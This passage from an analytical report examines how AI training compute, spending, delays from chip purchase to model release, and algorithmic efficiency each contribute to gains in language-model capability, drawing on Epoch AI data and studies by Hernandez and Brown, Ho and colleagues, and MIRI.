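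which is greatest when T = 1/g. If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.35×, then g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is the limit that Epoch AI calculates, and on current trends runs will reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But the limit is sensitive to the pace of better methods. At 10× a year, which is the personal best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho for software progress, the best length is only 4.6 months, and GPT-4.5's run of three to five and a half months may already have been about as long as was worthwhile. Without any further lengthening, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to 3.6×.

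The concentration of AI chips in a few companies has more room to increase. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of that stock within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple their compute would require world spending on AI data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

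### Which money to count

Figures reported as "AI spending" may differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and which one to use depends on the question.

| Spending | Example | Amount | What it can help to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | OpenAI, 2024 | about $0.5 billion | Training compute of released models |
| All research and development compute | OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | Training compute and the search for better methods |
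| All compute, including serving users | OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | Size of the fleet |
| All expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | How long the company can keep paying |
| Capital spending on AI, worldwide | 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | Supply of chips to everyone |

Only the first row belongs in the identity for a run, and the others can grow at quite different rates. OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, or 2.4×, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The research and development part grew only 1.8×, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, because serving users took a larger share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4× a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that may also have gone to serving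 customers rather than research and development.

Salaries are a large part of the cost of a model, but they buy no computing operations. For GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and similar models, Epoch AI attributes 29% to 49% of development cost to research staff, 47% to 67% to hardware and 2% to 6% to energy. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 included $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for serving users and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Putting the whole $9.7 billion into the compute identity would overstate research and development compute by a factor of more than two, and compute for the final training runs by far more. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI counts the resulting gains as software progress.

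Reinforcement learning belongs in training compute, but a dollar spent on it buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on pre-training. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, and generating text uses a chip less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, a dollar buys between about a fifth and a half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. When a developer shifts its budget towards reinforcement learning, its training compute may therefore seem to stagnate even though its spending is still rising.

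Capital spending is the least directly tied to any one model. It pays for buildings and for hardware that will be used for years, and the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also takes effect only after a delay. Epoch AI warns that chip sales statistics are not a substitute, because they leave out servers, networks and buildings. Fattorini and colleagues found that servers account for 15% to 22% of the cost of a training run, and the connections across the cluster for 9% to 13%.

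### Experiments and final runs

The best public estimates suggest that leading developers spend most of their research and development compute on work other than final training runs, such as small experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu put the share for final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared the compute spending disclosed in each company's Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents with the estimated cost of the models it released one quarter later. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, though both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did.

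MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models the share is about 12%, which is a lower bound because they could not remove the associated experiments from the total. All these figures are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the operations.

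No comparable estimate exists for Anthropic, or for OpenAI after 2024. But if the share of research compute used for final training runs is close to a tenth, it can change a great deal from one year to the next. A company could triple the compute for its next run without renting more chips by raising the share from 10% to 30%, which would leave less for the experiments that produce better algorithms. It could also lower the share to run more experiments. The growth of a research budget is therefore poor evidence about the growth of training compute.

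### Whether the trend held in 2025 and 2026

Anson Ho of Epoch AI has written that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, but Epoch AI's dashboard still shows training compute growing 5× a year. Both can be true because the dashboard tracks the models that used the most compute, which have often not been the most capable.

The most capable models fell well behind the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of at most 1.55× a year. For example, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025). GPT-5 very likely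 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model and lacked the time to do the same at full scale.

The largest training runs stayed close to the trend until the middle of 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Analysts usually estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the record rose 25-fold in 28 months, or about 4× a year.

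The evidence after that is limited. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows the record cost of a run at roughly ten times GPT-4's. That is growth of about 2× a year over the 40 months since GPT-4's release, well below 3.5×, although the database has costs for only some models.

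Developers had the machines for bigger runs. Epoch AI lists the Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Running for 120 days at 35% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, it could have delivered about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's total. But for the largest run to keep growing 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have to reach nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. That would take about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for 120 days, and no single site was that large before the second half of 2026. Developers could have reached that total by joining several sites or using 8-bit numbers. More likely, the largest runs have fallen somewhat behind the trend, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

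The record of the most capable models matters more for the acceleration of 2024, and it leaves compute only a limited role. Suppose the whole threefold increase in compute over GPT-4 came in the year after September 2024. Using the k of 0.168 estimated from the LLaMA families, compute would have added 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 index units, in that year. This is about 4 ECI points, half of the increase in pace from 6 points a year to 14. If compute had grown more steadily, it would have contributed even less to the change.

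### The surge of 2012 to 2018

In an earlier period, spending clearly did drive a rapid rise in compute. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. If operations per dollar improved 1.35× a year, as they did later, cheaper chips explain ln 1.35/ln 11.5, or 12%, of the growth. Nearly all the rest came from using more chips for longer, which costs money.

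Budgets could grow so fast because they started so low. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the surge, was trained on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. Spending that small can grow tenfold every year for several years before it becomes a large expense. Epoch AI suggests, with low confidence, that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP, because larger runs needed a big dedicated cluster and better hardware.

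The measured speed of the surge also depends on two unusual systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play the board game Go and used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at a doubling every 3.4 months would have put GPT-4's compute at about half a million times AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-4 used well under a hundred times as much.

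Training budgets now have less room to grow. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and three more years of growth at 3.5× a year would bring the cost of the largest run to about $21 billion by mid-2028.

### Signs that a split has failed

The most common problem is that developers don't disclose their compute, so the newest and most important data points are guesses. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A good test is to estimate the same quantity in two ways and compare the growth rates as well as the levels. Epoch AI estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its electrical power and from its cloud bills. The two methods give similar results for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. But for the end of 2024 they give 384,000 and 506,000, so the fleet grew 4.5× in a year by one method and 3.2× by the other.

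Changing the number format can increase compute without more money or chips. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, though the operations are less precise. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers between two models, the operation count may double, which is 43% of a normal year's growth on a log scale. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits lower precision with an eightfold gain in operations for a given amount of power over ten years. An analyst should therefore use one format throughout or include a separate term for the change.

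Counting operations also misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter for reinforcement learning because the model has to generate so much text. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× by Epoch AI's index of such improvements, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. These gains appear in the identity as higher utilisation, so an analyst who holds utilisation constant will attribute them to something else.

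Leaving post-training (the stages after pre-training) out of a compute count once made almost no difference, because until about September 2024 most language models used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could then increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and a count that omitted it would miss half the total. There is also no agreed rule for whether a small model's operation count should include the work of a large model that generates its training data.

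## Tracing the delay between capital spending and new models

If higher spending caused an acceleration, spending must have risen before it, by about the time it takes to turn money into a released model. An analyst can check this by adding up the time taken by each step between a budget decision and a release, counting back that far from the date of the acceleration, and seeing whether spending rose around then. A later rise rules spending out, but a rise at the right time doesn't confirm it as the cause, because anything else that changed in the same months may be responsible.

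### The steps and how long they take

After setting a budget, a developer orders chips, waits for delivery, and installs them in a data centre with enough power. The developer then trains the model, does post-training, tests the model for safety, and releases it.

How long the early steps take depends mostly on the budget. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer spending less than $30 million hardly waits at all, because it can rent chips that are already running. Between $30 million and $1 billion, developers tend to buy their own chips, which takes about half a year. At around $3 billion, they need a new data centre, which takes one to two years.

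| Step | Usual duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order to delivery | About 6 months | Meta waited 6 months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips |
| Chip sale to operation | 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about 3 months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year |
| New data centre, if needed | 1 to 2 years | xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days |
| Training run | 3 to 5½ months | GPT-4.5 |
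| Post-training, testing and release | 2 to 7 months | GPT-4 took 7 months |

The last row has the thinnest evidence. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. If Amodei meant the version released in June 2024, the gap was two to five months.

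When a data centre has room for the new chips, the steps from sale to release take 8 to 18 months in total, and the order comes about six months before the sale. A developer that needs a new building should expect a year and a half to three years from the start of construction. Power can take longer still. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years in the United States, compared with 18 to 24 months for the building's shell. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

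These totals apply to chips that go straight into a training run. Denain and Wu found that developers use most of their research compute for other work. Chips bought for experiments take longer to contribute to a new model, because researchers have to use them to find a better method and then wait for the next big run to apply it. However, Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips to a run already under way, which shortens the delay.

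### From Colossus to Grok

xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the few with public dates for most of the steps. *Our gigafactory of compute*, published by xAI, puts the start of construction in May 2024, although Fortune (2024) reported that the company chose the site only in June. The first 100,000 chips were running at the start of September. Lockwood reports that, according to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. In early January 2025, Musk announced that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2. Tom's Hardware infers from the timing that the run used Colossus (*Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*).

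| Event | Date | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | Early May 2024 | 0 |
| First 100,000 chips running | Start of September 2024 | 4 |
| Grok 3 pre-training complete | Early January 2025 | 8 |
| Subscribers get Grok 3 | Mid-February 2025 | 9½ |
| Grok 3's date in Epoch AI's table | 9 April 2025 | 11 |
| Grok 4 released | 9 July 2025 | 14 |

The whole process took only nine and a half months, mainly because construction was so fast. xAI had heard estimates that the building would take 24 months. If it had, and the later steps had taken the same time, Grok 3 would have appeared in October 2026.

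The dates are safer to use than the advertised durations. xAI reports building the cluster in 122 days and doubling it in another 92, a total of 214 days, but its own timeline shows 276 days between the start of construction and full scale. Adding the two building times therefore underestimates the construction period by two months. The choice of release date matters about as much, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates Grok 3 nearly two months after subscribers could use it.

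In the same table, Grok 3 scored 138.7, below the 142.3 that o1 had already reached in December 2024. Grok 4 scored 147.4, just below the 148.8 of o3-pro, released a month earlier. Neither model set a record, so this very large investment did not affect a trend fitted to record-setting models.

xAI's next cluster has taken much longer to produce its intended model. Colossus 2 was already running at the end of 2025, and a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) confirms that Grok 5 was in training there in May 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but still had not done so in early December. Its engineers had meanwhile spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models. The company did release Grok 4.5 in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.6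 in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). A delay measured on one cluster is therefore a poor guide to the next, even within one company.

### Counting back from 2024

Epoch AI's fit with a single bend puts the acceleration in April 2024. Models released then would have used chips sold 8 to 18 months earlier, between October 2022 and early August 2023. Nvidia's sales to data centres show how much buyers spent in those months. NVIDIA (2023) reported $10.3 billion for the quarter to 30 July 2023, up 141% on the quarter before. NVIDIA (2024) reported $18.4 billion for the quarter to 28 January 2024, and Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA's Data Center 'Tipping Point' Tempts A.I. Brink with Cloud Giants* gives $3.6 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. The reported growth rates imply the other two figures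 in the table. The last column adds 8 and 18 months to the middle of each quarter.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data centre revenue | When models trained on those chips could appear |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $3.6 billion | August 2023 to June 2024 |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| July 2023 | $10.3 billion | February to December 2024 |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | May 2024 to March 2025 |
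| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | August 2024 to June 2025 |

The surge began in the quarter to July 2023. Spending from that quarter could have reached models released by April 2024 only if every step went quickly, and spending from later quarters would have arrived too late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this timing, because Anthropic probably trained it in early 2024, when chips from that quarter were coming into use. GPT-4 Turbo, which set a record on 9 April, fits badly, because OpenAI had launched its first version in November 2023 and most of its training probably came before those chips were running. The surge fits a change in September 2024 much better, since that date falls well within the range for three of the five quarters and at the very end of the range for a fourth.

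A data centre begun just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would normally have opened between late 2023 and late 2024, and its models would have followed at least five months later. Any money from the boom that reached models by April 2024 must therefore have gone towards buying or renting chips in buildings that were already built or under construction. Colossus and Nvidia's large Blackwell systems came too late for either date, and cloud customers could not use the Blackwell systems in quantity until about spring 2025. Alderson argues similarly in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that developers trained the leading models of late 2025 on chips installed by 2024, before most of the recent investment took effect.

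Even for September 2024, a good match in timing doesn't show that enough of the new computing capacity went where it would speed up progress. The most capable models of that period mostly used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so much of the new capacity must have gone to other uses. The surge in sales also lasted only about a year. The stock of chips kept growing quickly for longer, which could explain some, but probably not all, of a faster pace of capability improvement that continued into 2026.

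### Estimating the delay with a regression

A distributed-lag regression estimates the delays from the data instead of assuming them. With quarterly data, it takes the form

g(t) = a + β₀s(t) + β₁s(t−1) + … + β₈s(t−8) + e(t).

In this equation, g(t) is the rise in the capability index during quarter t, s(t) is the rise in the logarithm of spending, and e(t) is the part of g(t) that the equation doesn't explain. Each β measures the effect of spending growth a given number of quarters earlier. If spending affected capability only through chips, the coefficients for short delays should be near zero and those for longer delays positive. The sum of the coefficients is the total effect. If training compute rose in step with spending, the sum should be close to k, or just under 4 ECI points each time spending grows by a factor of e. A much larger sum would suggest that the coefficients include the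 effect of something else that grew with spending, such as hiring.

There aren't enough data to estimate this equation. Epoch AI's series of 17 record-setting models runs from December 2021 to November 2025, which gives 16 quarterly changes. The equation has ten coefficients, counting the constant, which leaves only six degrees of freedom for estimating its errors. If the spending data begin at the same time as the index, the first eight quarters are lost, leaving eight observations for ten unknowns. No model set a record in seven of the 16 quarters, so measured progress in those quarters is zero. Interpolating daily scores would increase the number of observations without adding information.

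The growth rate of spending also varies too little for the regression. Bogaart and colleagues report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled after GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. If spending grows at a constant rate, s(t) is the same in every quarter, and the regression can't separate its effect from the constant a.

Using the levels of spending and capability instead of their growth does little to identify the delay, because two steadily rising series correlate at almost any delay. If the logarithm of spending is a straight line, delaying it by a year leaves its correlation with capability exactly the same. Capability would correlate equally well with spending three years in the future. The only large departure from steady growth is the surge of 2023, and the index has one widely accepted break, so the estimated delay would effectively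 depend on a single pair of events.

The delay also changes. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning and deployment, though it says the figure could be as low as four months. The β coefficients are estimated as if the delay were fixed, so when it lengthens, they spread a single effect across many quarters. Requiring the coefficients to follow a smooth curve leaves fewer parameters to estimate, but the result then depends heavily on the curve chosen.

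### False dates and early accelerations

An analyst can check how easily a coincidence could pass the timing test by repeating it with placebo dates, which are false dates for the surge in spending. If many false dates also pass, passing with the true date is only weak evidence that the spending is linked to the new models.

Many possible dates for a spending surge would fit the timing of the 2024 acceleration. The 90% interval for the single-bend date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. With a delay of 8 to 18 months, a surge at any time from September 2021 to December 2023 could have preceded a bend in that interval. A surge placed at random in the four years covered by the index would therefore fit about half the time. Even if a surge that caused the acceleration were certain to fit, finding a fit would only double the odds that spending was the cause.

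An acceleration that began before the money could have arrived would also count against spending as the cause. The lull before spring 2024 in Epoch AI's index mildly favours the spending explanation, although a return to the earlier pace would look the same. The time-horizon data are less clear, because a few of the break dates from the re-fit in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* came months before Nvidia's sales jumped.

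### When the order of events misleads

Good results attract money, often in less time than it takes for spending to produce a better model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company was expected to double its quarterly compute spending to about $6 billion in the second quarter. A correlation between capability and spending within one or two quarters is therefore more likely to reflect investors and customers responding to good models than spending improving the models. Adding future spending to the regression can reveal this. Next year's spending can't have improved this year's models, so a large coefficient on it is evidence that results drive spending or that a third factor drives both.

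Expectations are one such factor, because a company that believes AI is about to become more valuable will hire researchers and order chips at the same time. In 2025, for example, Meta offered leading researchers very large pay packages and signed large cloud contracts within months of each other. If the researchers improved the next model before most of the chips arrived, an analyst who regressed progress on spending would attribute the improvement to the chips.

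Renting also breaks the link between a company's own capital spending and its models. xAI paid for Colossus in 2024, but in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, with supply increasing during May and June. Anthropic could get capacity within weeks that would have taken years to build. A company-by-company comparison would show the capital spending at xAI in 2024 and any resulting capability at Anthropic two years later. Worldwide spending figures avoid that mismatch, but they include spending on chips that no leading developer uses.

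Release dates can also be misleading, because developers use models internally before they sell them. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* describes such a period before the July 2026 release of Grok 4.5. Internal use makes the delay from spending to capability look longer than it was. It also lets a model help develop its successor before the public index lists the earlier model.

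### One unusually large run

A developer can also produce a burst of progress by bringing a large training run forward. Suppose its largest run normally grows fivefold a year, from 1 unit of compute to 5, 25 and 125. In the first year it puts many more of its chips into a single run and reaches 25 a year early. It can't do this again, so the second year's run is also 25 and the third year's is 125, as they would have been anyway. On a log scale, compute grew twice as fast as usual in the first year and not at all in the second. A trend fitted after the first year would show an acceleration, even though the developer's largest run was back on its usual path by the second year.

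Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks something like this may explain Anthropic's Mythos. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two, and its price, about five times higher, suggested a model about five times larger. If its training compute was also five times above trend, the k from the LLaMA families implies a gain of about 6 ECI points, or five months of progress at the recent pace. That is close to Mythos's four-month lead over the trend, although price is a poor guide to training compute. If this is the whole explanation, later models should return to the old trend. The faster pace could last if revenue from the large model paid for permanently faster growth in compute, but that growth would have to appear in the budgets for later training runs.

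### ChatGPT and late deliveries as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. ChatGPT's release comes fairly close, because it transformed demand for AI without raising the capability record. Epoch AI's table dates GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, to March 2022. Nvidia's quarterly sales more than doubled about six months after the release, which is roughly how long buyers wait for chips, and the faster progress of 2024 followed after a plausible delay. The boom did not contribute to the record GPT-4 set in March 2023, because OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out.

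However, ChatGPT's release can isolate the effect of compute only if it influenced later models solely by increasing spending on chips. It also drew researchers into the field, gave developers a huge supply of user conversations, and pushed Google and others to compete harder. Every leading developer felt these effects at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. At best, comparing progress before and after ChatGPT gives the combined effect of the boom.

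Delivery delays are more promising, because the developer has already made its plans and hired its staff when the chips fail to arrive. If two similar developers ordered chips at the same time and one received them six months late, the later gap between their models would be mostly due to compute. Technical faults can also leave a developer with less usable compute than it planned for. In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that slow connections and mismatched chips prevented SpaceX from using Colossus 1 with its other data centres as planned, so it had paid for more compute than it could readily use to train Grok.

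But chip delays are rarely random. A supplier short of chips may serve its largest customers first, and those customers may also have the best researchers. A developer whose chips are late can rent others, which reduces the measured effect of the delay. It can also put its staff to work on efficiency, which may even make the delay look beneficial. A delay that affects a whole generation of chips, as with Blackwell, again leaves no comparison group. A convincing study would need order and delivery dates for several developers and the reason for each delay, and developers don't publish those records.

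## Estimating the contribution of algorithms from published models

Analysts have two ways to estimate the growth of algorithmic efficiency from published models. They can choose a level of capability and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls, or they can fit an equation that predicts capability from compute and date. Both methods give an average rate over several years, and the published averages for language models differ by more than a factor of ten.

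### Compute needed for a fixed capability

An early example of the first method comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) worked out how much compute later classifiers needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They did this mostly by retraining the classifiers. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Most of the gain came from faster learning, since the 2019 design needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations in each.

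Even in this controlled setting, the result depends on details that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how quickly a network adjusts during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of later designs by a factor of two to four.

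Nobody outside the companies can retrain a frontier language model, so analysts use published scores and estimates of training compute:

1. Choose a capability level, or a narrow band of scores.
2. List the models that reached it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Starting with the first of them, keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier one.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. Its slope gives the annual efficiency gain.

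With only two models, the last step reduces to

gain a year = (F₁/F₂)^(1/(t₂ − t₁)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the training compute of the earlier and the later model, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates in years. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored the same company's Qwen2.5-72B about 7.5 months later, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That implies a gain of 10^(12/7.5), or 40× a year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers, so it achieves its scores partly by using more inference compute.

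MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, applies these steps to models released between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.) Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve capability levels. The median gain was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57×. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

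Ho and colleagues used the same method in 2025 to check their main results, with bands 0.3 units wide on their capability index. Their estimates of the efficiency gain ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The estimate was 300× for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 but only 10× for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. Efficiency can hardly have improved at such different rates for almost the same capability, so most of the difference must be noise.

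### Short gaps and wasteful models

The method gives misleading rates when two similar models come out close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million times. The two companies had been using different methods all along, so the fivefold saving didn't arise in that month, but the formula treats it as a change over time.

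Errors in the compute estimates have the same effect. If an analyst overestimates the earlier model's compute by a factor of two, the annual gain comes out 4,096 times too high when the models are a month apart, but only 1.26 times too high when they are three years apart. Hernandez and Brown had already described this problem for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it again two months later with a fifth of the compute, a gain equivalent to more than 15,000× a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that short-run results from a single team shouldn't be compared with the long-run progress of a whole field.

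Scher's main analysis left out models with uncertain compute estimates. Including them made Grok 4 the first model at one of the levels, and that one model raised the estimated gain there from 2.1× to 2.65 × 10¹⁶× a year.

A critic objected that even the main results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a capability level, some of the later fall in compute comes from removing that model's inefficiency. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week later and probably used much less compute. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic accepted that the results were not mainly due to those models. Missing models may also affect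 the estimates. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and may have reached the same level with less compute, but there is no good compute estimate for o1, so the trend line at that level starts with Grok 3.

Whether to include wasteful models depends on the question. An estimate of how soon a cheap equivalent of a new model will appear should include them, because they were the first to reach their level. Explaining the pace of the frontier instead requires the efficiency of the record-setting models themselves, because the efficiency of developers who are catching up may improve faster than the frontier's. Those developers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and they already know that the capability is achievable.

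Under the accounting model, the two rates probably differ. With the average k of 0.168 from the LLaMA families, an annual gain of 57× would alone add 0.168 × ln 57, or 0.68 index units, a year. Frontier models gained only 0.55 units a year from all causes combined.

### Fitting capability to compute and date

The second method uses all the models at once. When Ho and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024, they measured how well each model predicted text. They started from a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error L falls as models and training sets grow:

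L = A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The analysis then multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that the same N and D predict a smaller error for a model published later. The estimated growth rates are those that best explain why newer models make smaller errors than their size and data alone would predict. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of efficiency.

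The data covered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation, mainly by how well each predicted the error of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. Pooling the ten best versions gave almost the same central figure but a much wider interval, from 1.6× to 256×.

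Real progress is less smooth than the exponential curve in this equation. In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. The central estimate is equivalent to almost two years of average progress.

In 2025 they replaced prediction error with the capability index and fitted C = k ln F + b, which gave their central estimate of 6× a year. Rearranging the equation shows why that estimate is so uncertain:

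ln(efficiency gain a year) = (annual rise in C)/k − annual rise in ln F.

Their figures imply that C rose by 0.55 a year and ln F by about 1.5. Dividing by a smaller k makes the first term larger, because when compute adds less to capability, more of it is needed to match the gain from a better method. Each of the three families has only four models, so k depends on a few scores.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain a year | 95% interval |
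|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, which gave 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year. That k is probably too high, because the models with more compute also tended to use newer methods. Fitting compute and date in one regression gave a gain of 20× a year. Central estimates from the same models can therefore range from 2.7× to 20× a year, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from that of time.

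### Why the estimates run from 1.1× to 300×

In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training, and the estimates' error bars extended from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The central estimates also differ widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Central gain a year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
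| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, k from families | Capability index, frontier models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fixed bands | Capability index, models catching up | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI | Benchmark average, models catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2× to 30,000× across levels |

Studies that measure text prediction exclude the effect of post-training, which has greatly improved reasoning models. Studies based on benchmarks include some of that effect, but they usually lack figures for the compute used in post-training, so gains from that compute look like gains in efficiency. Developers may also train for particular benchmarks, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are on other tasks.

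The shortage of data is probably the biggest problem. These analyses can only include models with a release date, a capability score and a compute estimate. Few models have all three, so small changes to the data can change the results a lot. When Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 study's interval with updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×, although the central figure stayed at about 3×.

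*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates with similar halving times (8, 6 and 7.5 months), but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The first is the 2024 result for pre-training, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the falling price of using open models at a given level of performance and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The price of running a model need not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one.

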